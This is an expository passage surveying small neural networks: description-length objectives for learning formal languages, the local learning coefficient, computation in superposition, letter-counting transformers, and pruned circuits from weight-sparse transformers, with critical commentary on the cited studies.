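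The large gaps under L1 and L2 arise instead because an exact LSTM counter needs its gates almost fully open or shut, which takes large inputs to the gates. The golden network uses 16 weights and biases of size 127 or 254 for its memory and gates, and they account for nearly all of its penalty. L1 and L2 therefore penalize exact counting in this kind of network, and the size of the gaps is better evidence about LSTM gates than about simplicity in general.

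Only description length gives the golden network the best score. The golden and best trained networks fit the training strings almost equally well, so nearly all of the 1,960-bit difference comes from the trained network's weights, which take more bits to encode.

Lan and colleagues also found that the golden network had the minimum description length among the nearby weight settings they tried. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they moved all the weights at once in random directions, and almost any such move turns simple fractions into long ones. A network with simple but wrong weights would probably look like a minimum too.

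### Searches that start from the exact answer

Abudy and colleagues ran a more demanding test on six languages. They started each search from a golden network and checked whether searching under each objective kept that network, improved it or replaced it with a worse one.

The languages are aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, arithmetic syntax and Toy-English. Dyck-1 consists of matched parentheses, and Dyck-2 adds matched brackets. Arithmetic syntax consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and Toy-English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ needs two counters, while Dyck-2 and arithmetic syntax need a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

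Only two of the six golden networks, those for arithmetic syntax and Toy-English, were built by hand. The others came from earlier searches. Three are from *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), which started from random networks and used description length to guide the search. Several of the networks it found were small enough for the researchers to prove them correct for strings of any length. For addition, another of the paper's tasks, 100 training examples were enough to find a network that the researchers could prove always adds correctly, while the best standard recurrent network reached about 75% accuracy.

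Description length changes in jumps as a weight moves from one fraction to another, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of networks, copies the better-scoring ones with random changes to their weights, neurons or connections, and discards the worse-scoring ones.

They then compared each selected network's |D:H| on a test set with the optimum, which is the score of the true probabilities. Each table entry gives the network's size in bits, then the percentage by which its test score is worse than that optimum. The searches without a penalty were limited to networks at most three times the size of the golden network.

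| Language | Golden size | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139; 0.1% | 460; 0.2%† | 600; 11.4%† | 430; 13.0%† |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241; 0.0% | 366; 0.1% | 602; 3.2%† | 736; 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113; 0.1% | 753; 7.5%† | 1,140; 10.7%† | 353; 15.1%† |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327; 2.0% | 1,629; 16.1%† | 2,248; 21.3%† | 1,757; 12.5%† |
| Arithmetic syntax | 967 | 431; −0.4% | 1,268; 1.0%† | 1,200; 1.4%† | 3,004; 7.0%† |
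| Toy-English | 870 | 414; 2.0%† | 1,215; 12.6%† | 1,330; 21.0%† | 2,625; 39.4%† |

The dagger marks networks that gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. Their true score is infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰ to get a finite one.

In the aⁿbⁿ row, the golden network takes 139 bits, and the training data take another 1,532. Without a penalty, the search found a network that saved 44 bits on the data but was 291 bits longer, so it is better by cross-entropy but 247 bits worse by description length. On the test, it does 13% worse than the optimum.

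When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and let the search change only weights and biases, the differences on the two simplest languages almost disappeared, with no method more than 0.2% off on either. On Toy-English the methods still differed, with gaps of 0.8% for description length, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2. They list one random seed for the experiments, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones are hard to explain that way.

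Gradient descent also moved away from the exact answer. Three languages had golden networks that it could train, so Abudy and colleagues started from those weights and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. These are the test gaps before and after:

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
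| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The damage is slight without a penalty and larger with one. All nine runs ended with a worse test score than they started with.

### When the objective is to blame

These experiments show that a trained network can be less accurate than a hand-built one, or need more parameters, for reasons other than gradient descent failing to find the better design. The searches started from the exact solution and moved away from it because the objective gave a worse network a better score. A stronger optimiser would not have helped, and might have moved further away.

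How far this applies to the earlier cases depends on the training data. Fitting accidental patterns in the examples lowers the loss only when the examples are limited. Someone training a network to add ten-digit numbers can generate new sums indefinitely, and with enough of them, wrong answers no longer lower the cross-entropy. A penalty on large weights could still steer training away from the correct solution, as it does for LSTM counters. But for AdderBoard's small networks, the more likely explanation is still that training has difficulty finding the solution.

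In Abudy and colleagues' experiments, description length led to much smaller errors than the other objectives. They say that it alone behaved as a good objective should, because it always led to a network at least as good as the golden one, but their results don't quite support this. For Dyck-2, the search replaced an exact network with one that was 252 bits shorter but had a test gap of 2%. For Toy-English, it selected a 414-bit network that gave zero probability to something grammatical. With limited data, description length can also favour a wrong network if getting a rare case right takes more bits than it saves.

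### Hand-built networks are often too large

A careful human design can be far from the smallest solution. The same searches cut the two hand-built networks by more than half, from 967 to 431 bits for arithmetic syntax and from 870 to 414 for Toy-English.

These figures exaggerate the savings available to an exact network. The 414-bit network is wrong about some sentences, so it is not a smaller version of the same solution. The 431-bit network may be close to correct but not exact. It scored slightly better than the true probabilities on the test, which is possible because the test contains only expressions of up to 40 symbols. A network that gives short expressions a little too much probability can benefit from that limit.

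The search that changed only weights and biases reduced the arithmetic network from 967 to 635 bits, while its training and test scores stayed the same to two decimal places. So about a third of the bits in the human design were unnecessary, even with the architecture unchanged. The Dyck-2 network, which came from an earlier search, also shrank, from 579 to 490 bits, with no change in its scores.

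The size of a hand-built network is only an upper limit on the number of bits the task requires, just as it is for parameters. If a trained network is smaller, researchers should try to shrink the hand-built one automatically before treating the difference as evidence of a missing mechanism.

### The choice of code

A network's description length depends on which code people choose. Lan, Geyer and colleagues assigned 0 bits to a linear neuron, 2 to one that squares its input, 4 to a ReLU and 8 to a step function. They set these values by hand to match an intuitive idea of simplicity. Abudy and colleagues also let the search use whatever special functions the golden networks needed, such as the remainder after division by 3 for Dyck-2. With different bit values or functions, a different network could have the shortest description.

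The code can even influence the design. Lan and colleagues used 127 for their large weights because 128 has one more binary digit and would have taken two more bits each time it appeared.

The fraction code would also give odd results for some of the networks described earlier. It would use many bits for each cosine weight in the closed-form network for modular addition, and would encode every weight in the curve detector replica separately, although short formulas or programs generate both sets of weights. A code that allowed short programs would describe both networks in far fewer bits.

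The gradient-descent runs show how sensitive the fraction code is to tiny adjustments in the weights. Training without a penalty changed the test gaps by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, but the weights then took 20 to 34 times as many bits because short fractions had become long ones. Most of the extra bits probably do nothing useful, and careful rounding might have removed them.

A standard reply is that the choice of code matters less as descriptions get longer. Switching between two codes as powerful as a full programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But no general method can find the shortest program, so researchers use simpler codes like this one. And for a network of 139 bits, the translating program could easily be longer than the network.

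The objection mainly affects the sizes in bits and the success of description length as an objective, since both depend on the code. The failure of the usual objectives does not depend on the code, because the test scores that show it measure only the networks' predictions.

### Effective parameters

The local learning coefficient measures complexity without encoding individual weights. It depends on how much room there is to change a trained network's parameters before its loss rises noticeably.

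Suppose a network has two parameters and the loss may rise by at most ε. If the loss rises with the square of each parameter's distance from its trained value, each parameter can move by about √ε, so the area of acceptable settings is proportional to √ε × √ε = ε. If the second parameter has no effect, only the first has to stay close to its trained value, and the area is proportional to √ε. If the second parameter has no effect and the loss rises with the fourth power of the first parameter's distance, the area is proportional to ε^(1/4).

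| Effect on the loss | Acceptable area | λ | Effective parameters (2λ) | Shrinkage when ε falls by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters matter | ε | 1 | 2 | 100 times |
| One has no effect | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 10 times |
| One has no effect, the other a weak one | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 | About 3 times |

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with any number of parameters, the volume of acceptable settings near the trained one follows the law

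V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as ε gets small, where c is a constant and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If all d parameters matter in the ordinary way, λ = d/2, so 2λ works as an effective parameter count.

In the nine-parameter XOR network, for example, rescaling either of the two hidden neurons doesn't change the loss, so the network has at most seven effective parameters.

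The link to description length is that a larger target takes fewer bits to hit. Picking out an acceptable setting takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits, so each halving of the tolerance costs λ more bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version of this for two-part messages. If the sender has n examples, a suitable code exceeds the ideal length by

λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n

plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows. With a million examples, each effective parameter adds about 10 bits. The proof assumes that some setting of the network gives exactly the true probabilities, which is unlikely to hold for a language model.

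The choice of code still matters to some extent. This code gives short descriptions to whatever occupies a large part of the network's parameter space, so it depends on the architecture that the sender and receiver share, but not on whether a weight is a simple fraction.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion parameters saved at different stages of training. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

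This supports the general link more than the exact formula. The formula makes the number of bits per weight proportional to λ, but the reported straight lines are for the number of values, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that number. Urdshals and colleagues also left some stages of training out of the fits. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is large for a language model. In the usual units, it means that the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by about 39%. However, they report similar results for other limits.

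Nobody can yet calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Researchers estimate it by making many small random changes to the parameters, biased towards low loss and the trained values, and measuring how far the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on the settings of this procedure and probably differs from the true value. The rounding experiments are useful partly as an independent check.

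Even an exact λ would not measure the information stored in a weight's precision. Boué's formula has one parameter, and changing it very slightly ruins the fit. But close enough to the right value, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so λ is 1/2 and the effective count is one. The 400 bits of data affect only the constant c, which is not part of λ. Rounding the parameter to 8 bits would show that the fit depends on this precision, because every value after the first would be lost.

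The coefficient is also local. It measures how much the weights can change around one solution without raising the loss much, so a high value doesn't rule out a much simpler network with completely different weights.

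## Designs for computing with few neurons, and whether training finds them

A network can have many parameters but too few neurons to give each non-linear function its own. Researchers have designed networks in which functions share neurons, so that a layer of 50 neurons can compute more than 50 functions. They have also trained networks under the same shortage to see whether gradient descent finds the same designs.

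Sharing neurons relies on few inputs being active (non-zero) at once. Superposition, introduced with the curve detectors, is a way of representing more features than there are neurons. In computation in superposition, the layer also computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats storing features and computing new ones as separate problems.

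### The AND of every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a network for a task they call Universal AND. The network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output, for every pair, whether both are 1. One neuron can compute this for one pair using ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as in the XOR network. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so this simple method needs 4,950 neurons.

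The shared design connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Each neuron outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. A final linear layer computes the AND of inputs 1 and 2 by averaging the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1. Any given pair then shares about ten neurons. With three inputs active, the reading for inputs 1 and 2 comes out on average as follows:

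| Active inputs | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.03 | 0 |

The errors are always upward, because an extra active input can raise a neuron's output but never lower it. They are worst when exactly one input of the pair is active. Each of the other active inputs then adds p to the reading on average, where p is the probability of a connection. Halving p halves this error, but only a quarter as many neurons connect to both inputs of a pair, so the builder needs four times as many neurons to compensate. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons.

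The number of inputs matters in this argument only because the design has to work for every pair at once. With 10,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and p = 0.05, a pair still shares ten neurons on average, but more than 2,000 of the 50 million pairs would share none. Slightly denser connections solve this. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² m/√d and prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a maximum error of ε, the number of neurons needed grows only as 1/ε² times a power of log m.

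That result is about very large m. The proof uses about log⁸ m/ε² neurons, which for 100 inputs is roughly 200,000 even before dividing by ε², far more than one neuron per pair. The example above uses only 1,000 neurons because it tolerates larger errors and has no guarantee for any particular pair.

When the inputs are in superposition, one layer needs about √m neurons. A deep network needs about m^(2/3) neurons, plus extra layers that remove errors before they build up.

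Hänni and colleagues prove that the first layer doesn't have to be designed, because a wide enough layer of random positive and negative weights also works. When both inputs of a pair are active, their weights reinforce each other in some neurons and partly cancel in others. After the ReLU, these two groups of neurons differ in average output, and a linear layer can read the difference. A researcher may therefore be able to read the AND of two features from a network that never learned to compute it, so finding such a reading in a trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

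### A lower limit on size

A working design gives only an upper bound on the number of neurons a task needs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds.

Their basic argument is a count of parameter settings. If a network with a fixed layout can carry out any reordering of m inputs, depending on its parameters, then each of the m! reorderings needs a different setting. B bits of parameters allow at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(m!). For 1,000 inputs, that is about 8,530 bits. A single square layer with 8 bits per weight would need at least 33 neurons.

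The same reasoning covers a layout that can compute the AND of any m′ chosen pairs. Up to constant factors, the limits and the best design that Adler and Shavit found are:

| | No network can use less than | Their design uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | √(m′ log m′) | √m′ · log m′ |
| Parameters | m′ log m′ bits | m′ log² m′ parameters, with a constant average number of bits each |

The design makes no errors when the number of active inputs is below a fixed limit. The lower bound in bits holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network is wrong on a small enough share of the inputs.

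In the design above, Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set of neurons and use the neurons that two inputs share to compute the output for that pair. Adler and Shavit instead mostly give each output its own random set and send both of that output's inputs to it, which works best when each input appears in few outputs. They report that later research found this arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent.

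A lower bound can refute some claims that building circuits never could. A layer of n neurons with all of its inputs and outputs in superposition cannot compute far more than n²/log n features of this kind, so any claim that it does is wrong, whatever mechanism the claim describes. But n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n, so a researcher may find many more features in a layer than the layer computes.

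The bound on neurons assumes square layers. Hänni and colleagues' first design gets below it because every input and output has its own slot, so a few neurons can have an enormous number of weights. The counting argument also requires a family of tasks. Ten-digit addition is a single fixed task, so the argument sets no minimum for the networks on AdderBoard. The proof that one neuron can't compute XOR applies to a single task, but it depends on the details of XOR, so addition would need a new argument.

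### A dense solution to the all-pairs task

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on Universal AND. The main version had 100 inputs, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The final layer had ten million weights, so only neurons were scarce. Most pairs have no active input, so Newgas weighted the loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally.

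Training found a solution in which every neuron reads every input. Each neuron uses only two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently assigned to the inputs at random. Typical values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

| Weights on the pair | Share of neurons | Neither active | First only | Second only | Both |
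|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final layer adds the averages of the top and bottom groups, subtracts the averages of the two middle groups, and multiplies by four. This gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four possible pairs of input values, which is AND. The third active input disturbs every neuron, but averaging over hundreds of neurons removes much of the disturbance. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error scales as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would halve the typical error.

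Networks of almost every width learned this design, with more noise in the narrower ones. Even networks with 4,950 neurons learned it, although that was enough to give each pair its own neuron and get perfect answers. The design broke down when more inputs were active. From about ten active inputs, especially with 100 neurons or fewer, some networks output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, and in others the first layer stayed near its random starting values.

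Newgas offers two reasons why training produces the dense solution rather than the sparse one: the dense solution averages over more neurons, and weight decay favours spreading a computation over many small weights. The first reason is less convincing at the sizes he used. His estimate favours the dense solution when the number of active inputs is well below √d/log² m. In the main experiment that value is about 1.5, and three inputs were active. The estimate leaves out constants, so it favours neither design there. The sparse design would hardly be sparse at this size anyway, because its formula gives a connection probability of 0.67. The clear difference between the two designs is the negative weight.

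The trained solution is closer to Hänni and colleagues' random layer. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the final layer, a similar pattern of readings appeared. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor, so the description of the first layer explains an improvement over random weights. One could test the description directly by drawing the first-layer weights at random from the two values in the stated proportions, fitting a final layer, and checking whether the loss matches that of the trained network.

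### A baseline for a different task

A baseline without shared neurons helps to show whether a trained network shares neurons between functions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model, also called compressed computation, in which 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with few active at once. The obvious hand-built network without sharing computes 50 of the functions exactly and outputs zero for the others. If active inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, outputting zero for a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active. Because the network does this for half the functions, its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input.

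The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike. It seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to something else. The model stored its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons and added them to the output. Random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so each output also picked up a little of every other input. In effect, the neurons had to produce

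yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the grid of numbers M, the mixing matrix, describes this leakage. A network can lower its loss by producing part of the second term, without getting any better at the 100 ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with M scaled up and down. The advantage over the baseline grew with M, at least while M was small, and vanished when M was zero. To test whether mixing helped only by steering training towards a clever solution that would otherwise have been missed, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its loss immediately rose to the baseline or above. They also found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in 50 directions determined by M. A network they built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, though by less than the trained one did.

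The hand-built baseline suited the task people thought the network was doing. It exactly predicts the performance of 50 neurons that share nothing and compute only ReLUs, and the trained networks did no better on that task. But the original model also included mixing, which the baseline ignored, so a network without superposition could beat it. Beating a baseline is evidence of sharing only if no network without sharing could beat it on exactly the same task.

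### Changing the loss

A small change to the training objective did lead a network to share neurons among functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Their network learned only 50 of the 100 functions under the squared loss, but learned all 100 about equally well under the fourth-power loss.

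The reason is that higher powers penalize large errors more. Compare an error of 0.5 on one output with errors of 0.4 on two outputs. The squared loss is lower for the single large error (0.25 against 0.32), but the fourth-power loss is lower for the two smaller ones (0.051 against 0.063). All the tested exponents above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

In the trained network, each input strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An input's weights are about 0.34 to neurons in its codeword and −0.02 to the others. The second layer is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the first (the pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing a layer). To test the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons in another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords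 of equal length, the strongest output switched to the one for the other input.

They then built networks from this description, using a codeword for each input and three fitted numbers: the weight inside codewords, the weight outside them, and the scale of the second layer.

| Codewords in the hand-built network | Loss compared with the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 times |
| Equal use of every neuron | 1.67 times |
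| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 times |
| The trained network's own | 1.13 times |
| Equal use of every neuron, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 times |

The baseline that ignores half the functions has about 28 times the trained network's loss. The loss raises errors to the fourth power, which exaggerates these differences. A loss 1.12 times as high means typical errors about 3% larger, and one 28 times as high means typical errors about 2.3 times as large.

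This is one of the closest matches between a hand-built and a trained network in the cases so far. Both have 50 neurons and 10,000 weights, and their results could have varied widely between 1 and 28. With three fitted numbers, an accidental match is unlikely. The full description also includes the choice of five neurons out of 50 for each of 100 inputs, which takes about 2,100 bits to specify. The exact choice hardly matters, however, since a designed set of codewords did as well as the trained one.

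The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights and from details of the second layer. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation within codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not explain the rest.

### Two ways to count letters

A design can also predict how large a trained network has to be. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) studied a task in which the network must report, for each letter in a sequence, how often that letter occurs. For ABDDBB, the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32, and transformers with one attention layer followed by one hidden layer.

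One method, relation-based counting, uses attention to count by comparing each letter with all the others. In the simplest design, a special start token comes before the sequence. Each letter is represented by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the embeddings of different letters are perpendicular. The start token's embedding is the sum of all the letters' embeddings. Through attention, each letter adds to its own embedding one copy of the start token's embedding and one copy for every matching letter, including itself. Measured along the start token's direction, the result is 32 + 1 + the count, so each of the three Bs in the example gives 36 and the A gives 34. A single hidden neuron is enough to extract the count from this value.

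In the other method, inventory-based counting, attention averages the whole sequence without needing to compare letters. The hidden layer then uses 32 neurons, one per letter, to measure how much of each letter is in the average.

Which method is available depends on whether a head's attention is converted into proportions that add up to one, as it normally is. With the conversion, any signal that every letter carries arrives at the same total strength, however often a letter occurs, so it can't serve as a counter. A start token solves this problem because its share of the attention can vary with the count. Skipping the conversion also solves it.

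| Attention | Hidden neurons in the design | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions, with a start token | 1 | At or near 100% with one neuron |
| No proportions, with or without a start token | 1 | At or near 100% with one neuron |
| Proportions, no start token | 32 | Near 100% only from about 32 neurons |

These results are for embeddings of at least about 32 numbers. The agreement is close, and it includes a jump from 1 neuron to 32 caused by a change unrelated to the size of the hidden layer.

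Predictions for the size of the embedding are harder to check. With fewer than 32 numbers per embedding, the letters' embeddings can't all be perpendicular, and letters with overlapping embeddings add to each other's counts. But counts are whole numbers, so the network can round small errors away. Behrens and colleagues calculated how much overlap each design can tolerate.

The calculation gives 30 numbers per embedding for a single hidden neuron and no proportions, and 29 for inventory counting with fixed averaging. The trained networks had embeddings of only 23, 32 or 45 numbers, so the experiments could not confirm either figure precisely. Both figures also assume an ideal arrangement of embeddings, which the researchers could not construct.

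With 32 hidden neurons and no proportions, the formula gives 8, but the smallest hand-built network for this case needed 12, which agrees with the trained networks. When attention uses proportions, it can suppress weak matches between different letters, and a design based on binary codes for the letters also needs 8. This is close to the smallest successful networks that training found. The paper prints 7 for both values of 8, but its formulas give 8.

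Behrens and colleagues also built a network by hand that solves the task with only 4 numbers per embedding, but training never found a solution that small. They suspect that the design is hard to learn because it needs very high numerical precision.

### What a size threshold can confirm

A threshold is most useful for ruling out mechanisms. Inventory counting needs a neuron for each letter, so a network that counts 32 letters with one hidden neuron must be doing something else. This inference requires an argument that any network using the mechanism needs that many neurons. The size of one design is not enough. For example, ARC's design for finding the second-largest number has 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16.

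Failure below a threshold is weaker evidence, as the embeddings of 4 numbers show. Success above a threshold shows only that the network is large enough for the mechanism. Newgas's networks had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, but used the dense solution anyway. Behrens and colleagues could not tell which method the counting networks used, or whether they mixed the two, when the networks were large enough for both.

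Luck is a less plausible explanation when several thresholds move as predicted with changes in the architecture, but a different mechanism with the same requirements would produce the same thresholds. Behrens and colleagues had to look inside a network with a start token to find out what it was doing. They varied how much of the start token's embedding reached the hidden layer, and the network's predicted count changed with it, whichever letters they used.

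## Small circuits cut out of trained networks

The small networks discussed so far were designed, searched for or trained to be small from the start. Researchers can also get a small circuit by pruning a larger network, which means deleting everything it doesn't need for one task. Pruning seems to avoid the main weakness of hand-built networks, since a pruned circuit consists of the trained network's own neurons and weights. The circuit still needs testing, because those neurons may work differently without the rest of the network.

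### How pruning works

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a pruning procedure used at OpenAI on small language models trained on Python code. The procedure starts with a task and a target loss. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their usual target loss was 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

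The next step is to divide the network into nodes. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and each place in that list is a channel. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single layer's read from or write to one channel of the list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes three nodes and two edges.

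Each node then gets a switch. If the switch is off, the procedure replaces the node's activity with its average over the training data, at every position and on every input. This disrupts the rest of the network less than setting the activity to zero. For example, if a neuron's output always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on getting about 10, and using the average removes only the variation.

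The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k is the price of a node. An on–off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Finally, a search finds the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss, and a short fit rescales and shifts the output scores. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this last fit is justified in general.

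### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so even a few neurons can have thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. A neuron with so few connections can use only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many of them. Gao and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter of the nodes at each stage to be active at once.

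They then compared a sparse network with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse network's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of the dense network's at any given target loss, averaged over the tasks. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, since a larger network has more places to put those weights.

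As with the addition contests, the circuit sizes depend on what is counted. The networks have a dense table of 2,048 × 2,048 scores that helps predict each token from the one before. Pruning isn't applied to this table, so the circuit sizes leave out its roughly four million scores.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark:

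| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |
| Anything else | About zero | About zero |

A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the quote type to the last position, however many tokens lie in between. The network closes the string with a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

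This description is precise enough to build from, and it has some experimental support. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still works when the rest of the network is removed, and that deleting the circuit's few edges makes the network fail. Gao and colleagues also tested the claim that the attention head's query at the last position is always the same. When they replaced the query with a constant throughout the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so using the constant avoided about 82% of that increase.

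The circuit's four central components (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but closing strings uses only 9 of them, so the circuit doesn't cover everything these components do. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can understand individual weights on the full range of training data.

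### Predicting mistakes in nested lists

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Averaging is an unreliable way to count because two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a long nested list should look like a flat one.

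When Gao and colleagues made the nested lists longer, the full network did start closing them with too few brackets. An unmatched open bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with too many. These results are better evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the whole network made these mistakes on inputs not used in the pruning. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense networks of similar ability, which suggests that those networks count brackets in a similar way.

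The bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues had to simplify it by hand. In one case, an attention layer mostly repeated an earlier one, so they removed it and strengthened the earlier one to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work.

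### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights prevent them from working this way. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it difficult to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

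They have therefore tried using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse network alongside maps, called bridges, that translate activity between the two at every layer. In one experiment, they gave both networks a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse network to its value for a single quote, then used a bridge to translate that change into the dense network's activity. The dense network's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The method worked less well on a task where the network predicts whether a line of code should end in a colon. These early results are a step towards matching a simple network to a complicated one.

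### Circuits for things the network doesn't do

Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. A stricter test would replace each deleted node with values it takes on other training inputs instead of its average. This test was much harder for their early circuits to pass.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for signs that pruned circuits misrepresent the network they come from. He trained two-layer transformers on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of the three tasks, all three sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin.

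He then pruned a network for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the network continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, so it typically gave the correct word a probability above 95%. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

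This is possible because the choice of nodes can itself encode a solution. One of Drori's networks has 1,024 channels, which makes 8,192 nodes before counting the neurons and the channels inside attention heads. Specifying a choice of 30 nodes takes about 280 bits, while recording which of two words goes with each of his ten names takes only 10. The circuit can also build on the network's existing ability to distinguish male names from female ones.

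A low loss alone is weak evidence that the network uses a circuit. The smaller size of the real task's circuit, 10 nodes rather than 30, does count in its favour. Researchers could make this comparison routine by pruning the same network for several nonsense tasks and checking how much smaller the real task's circuit is.

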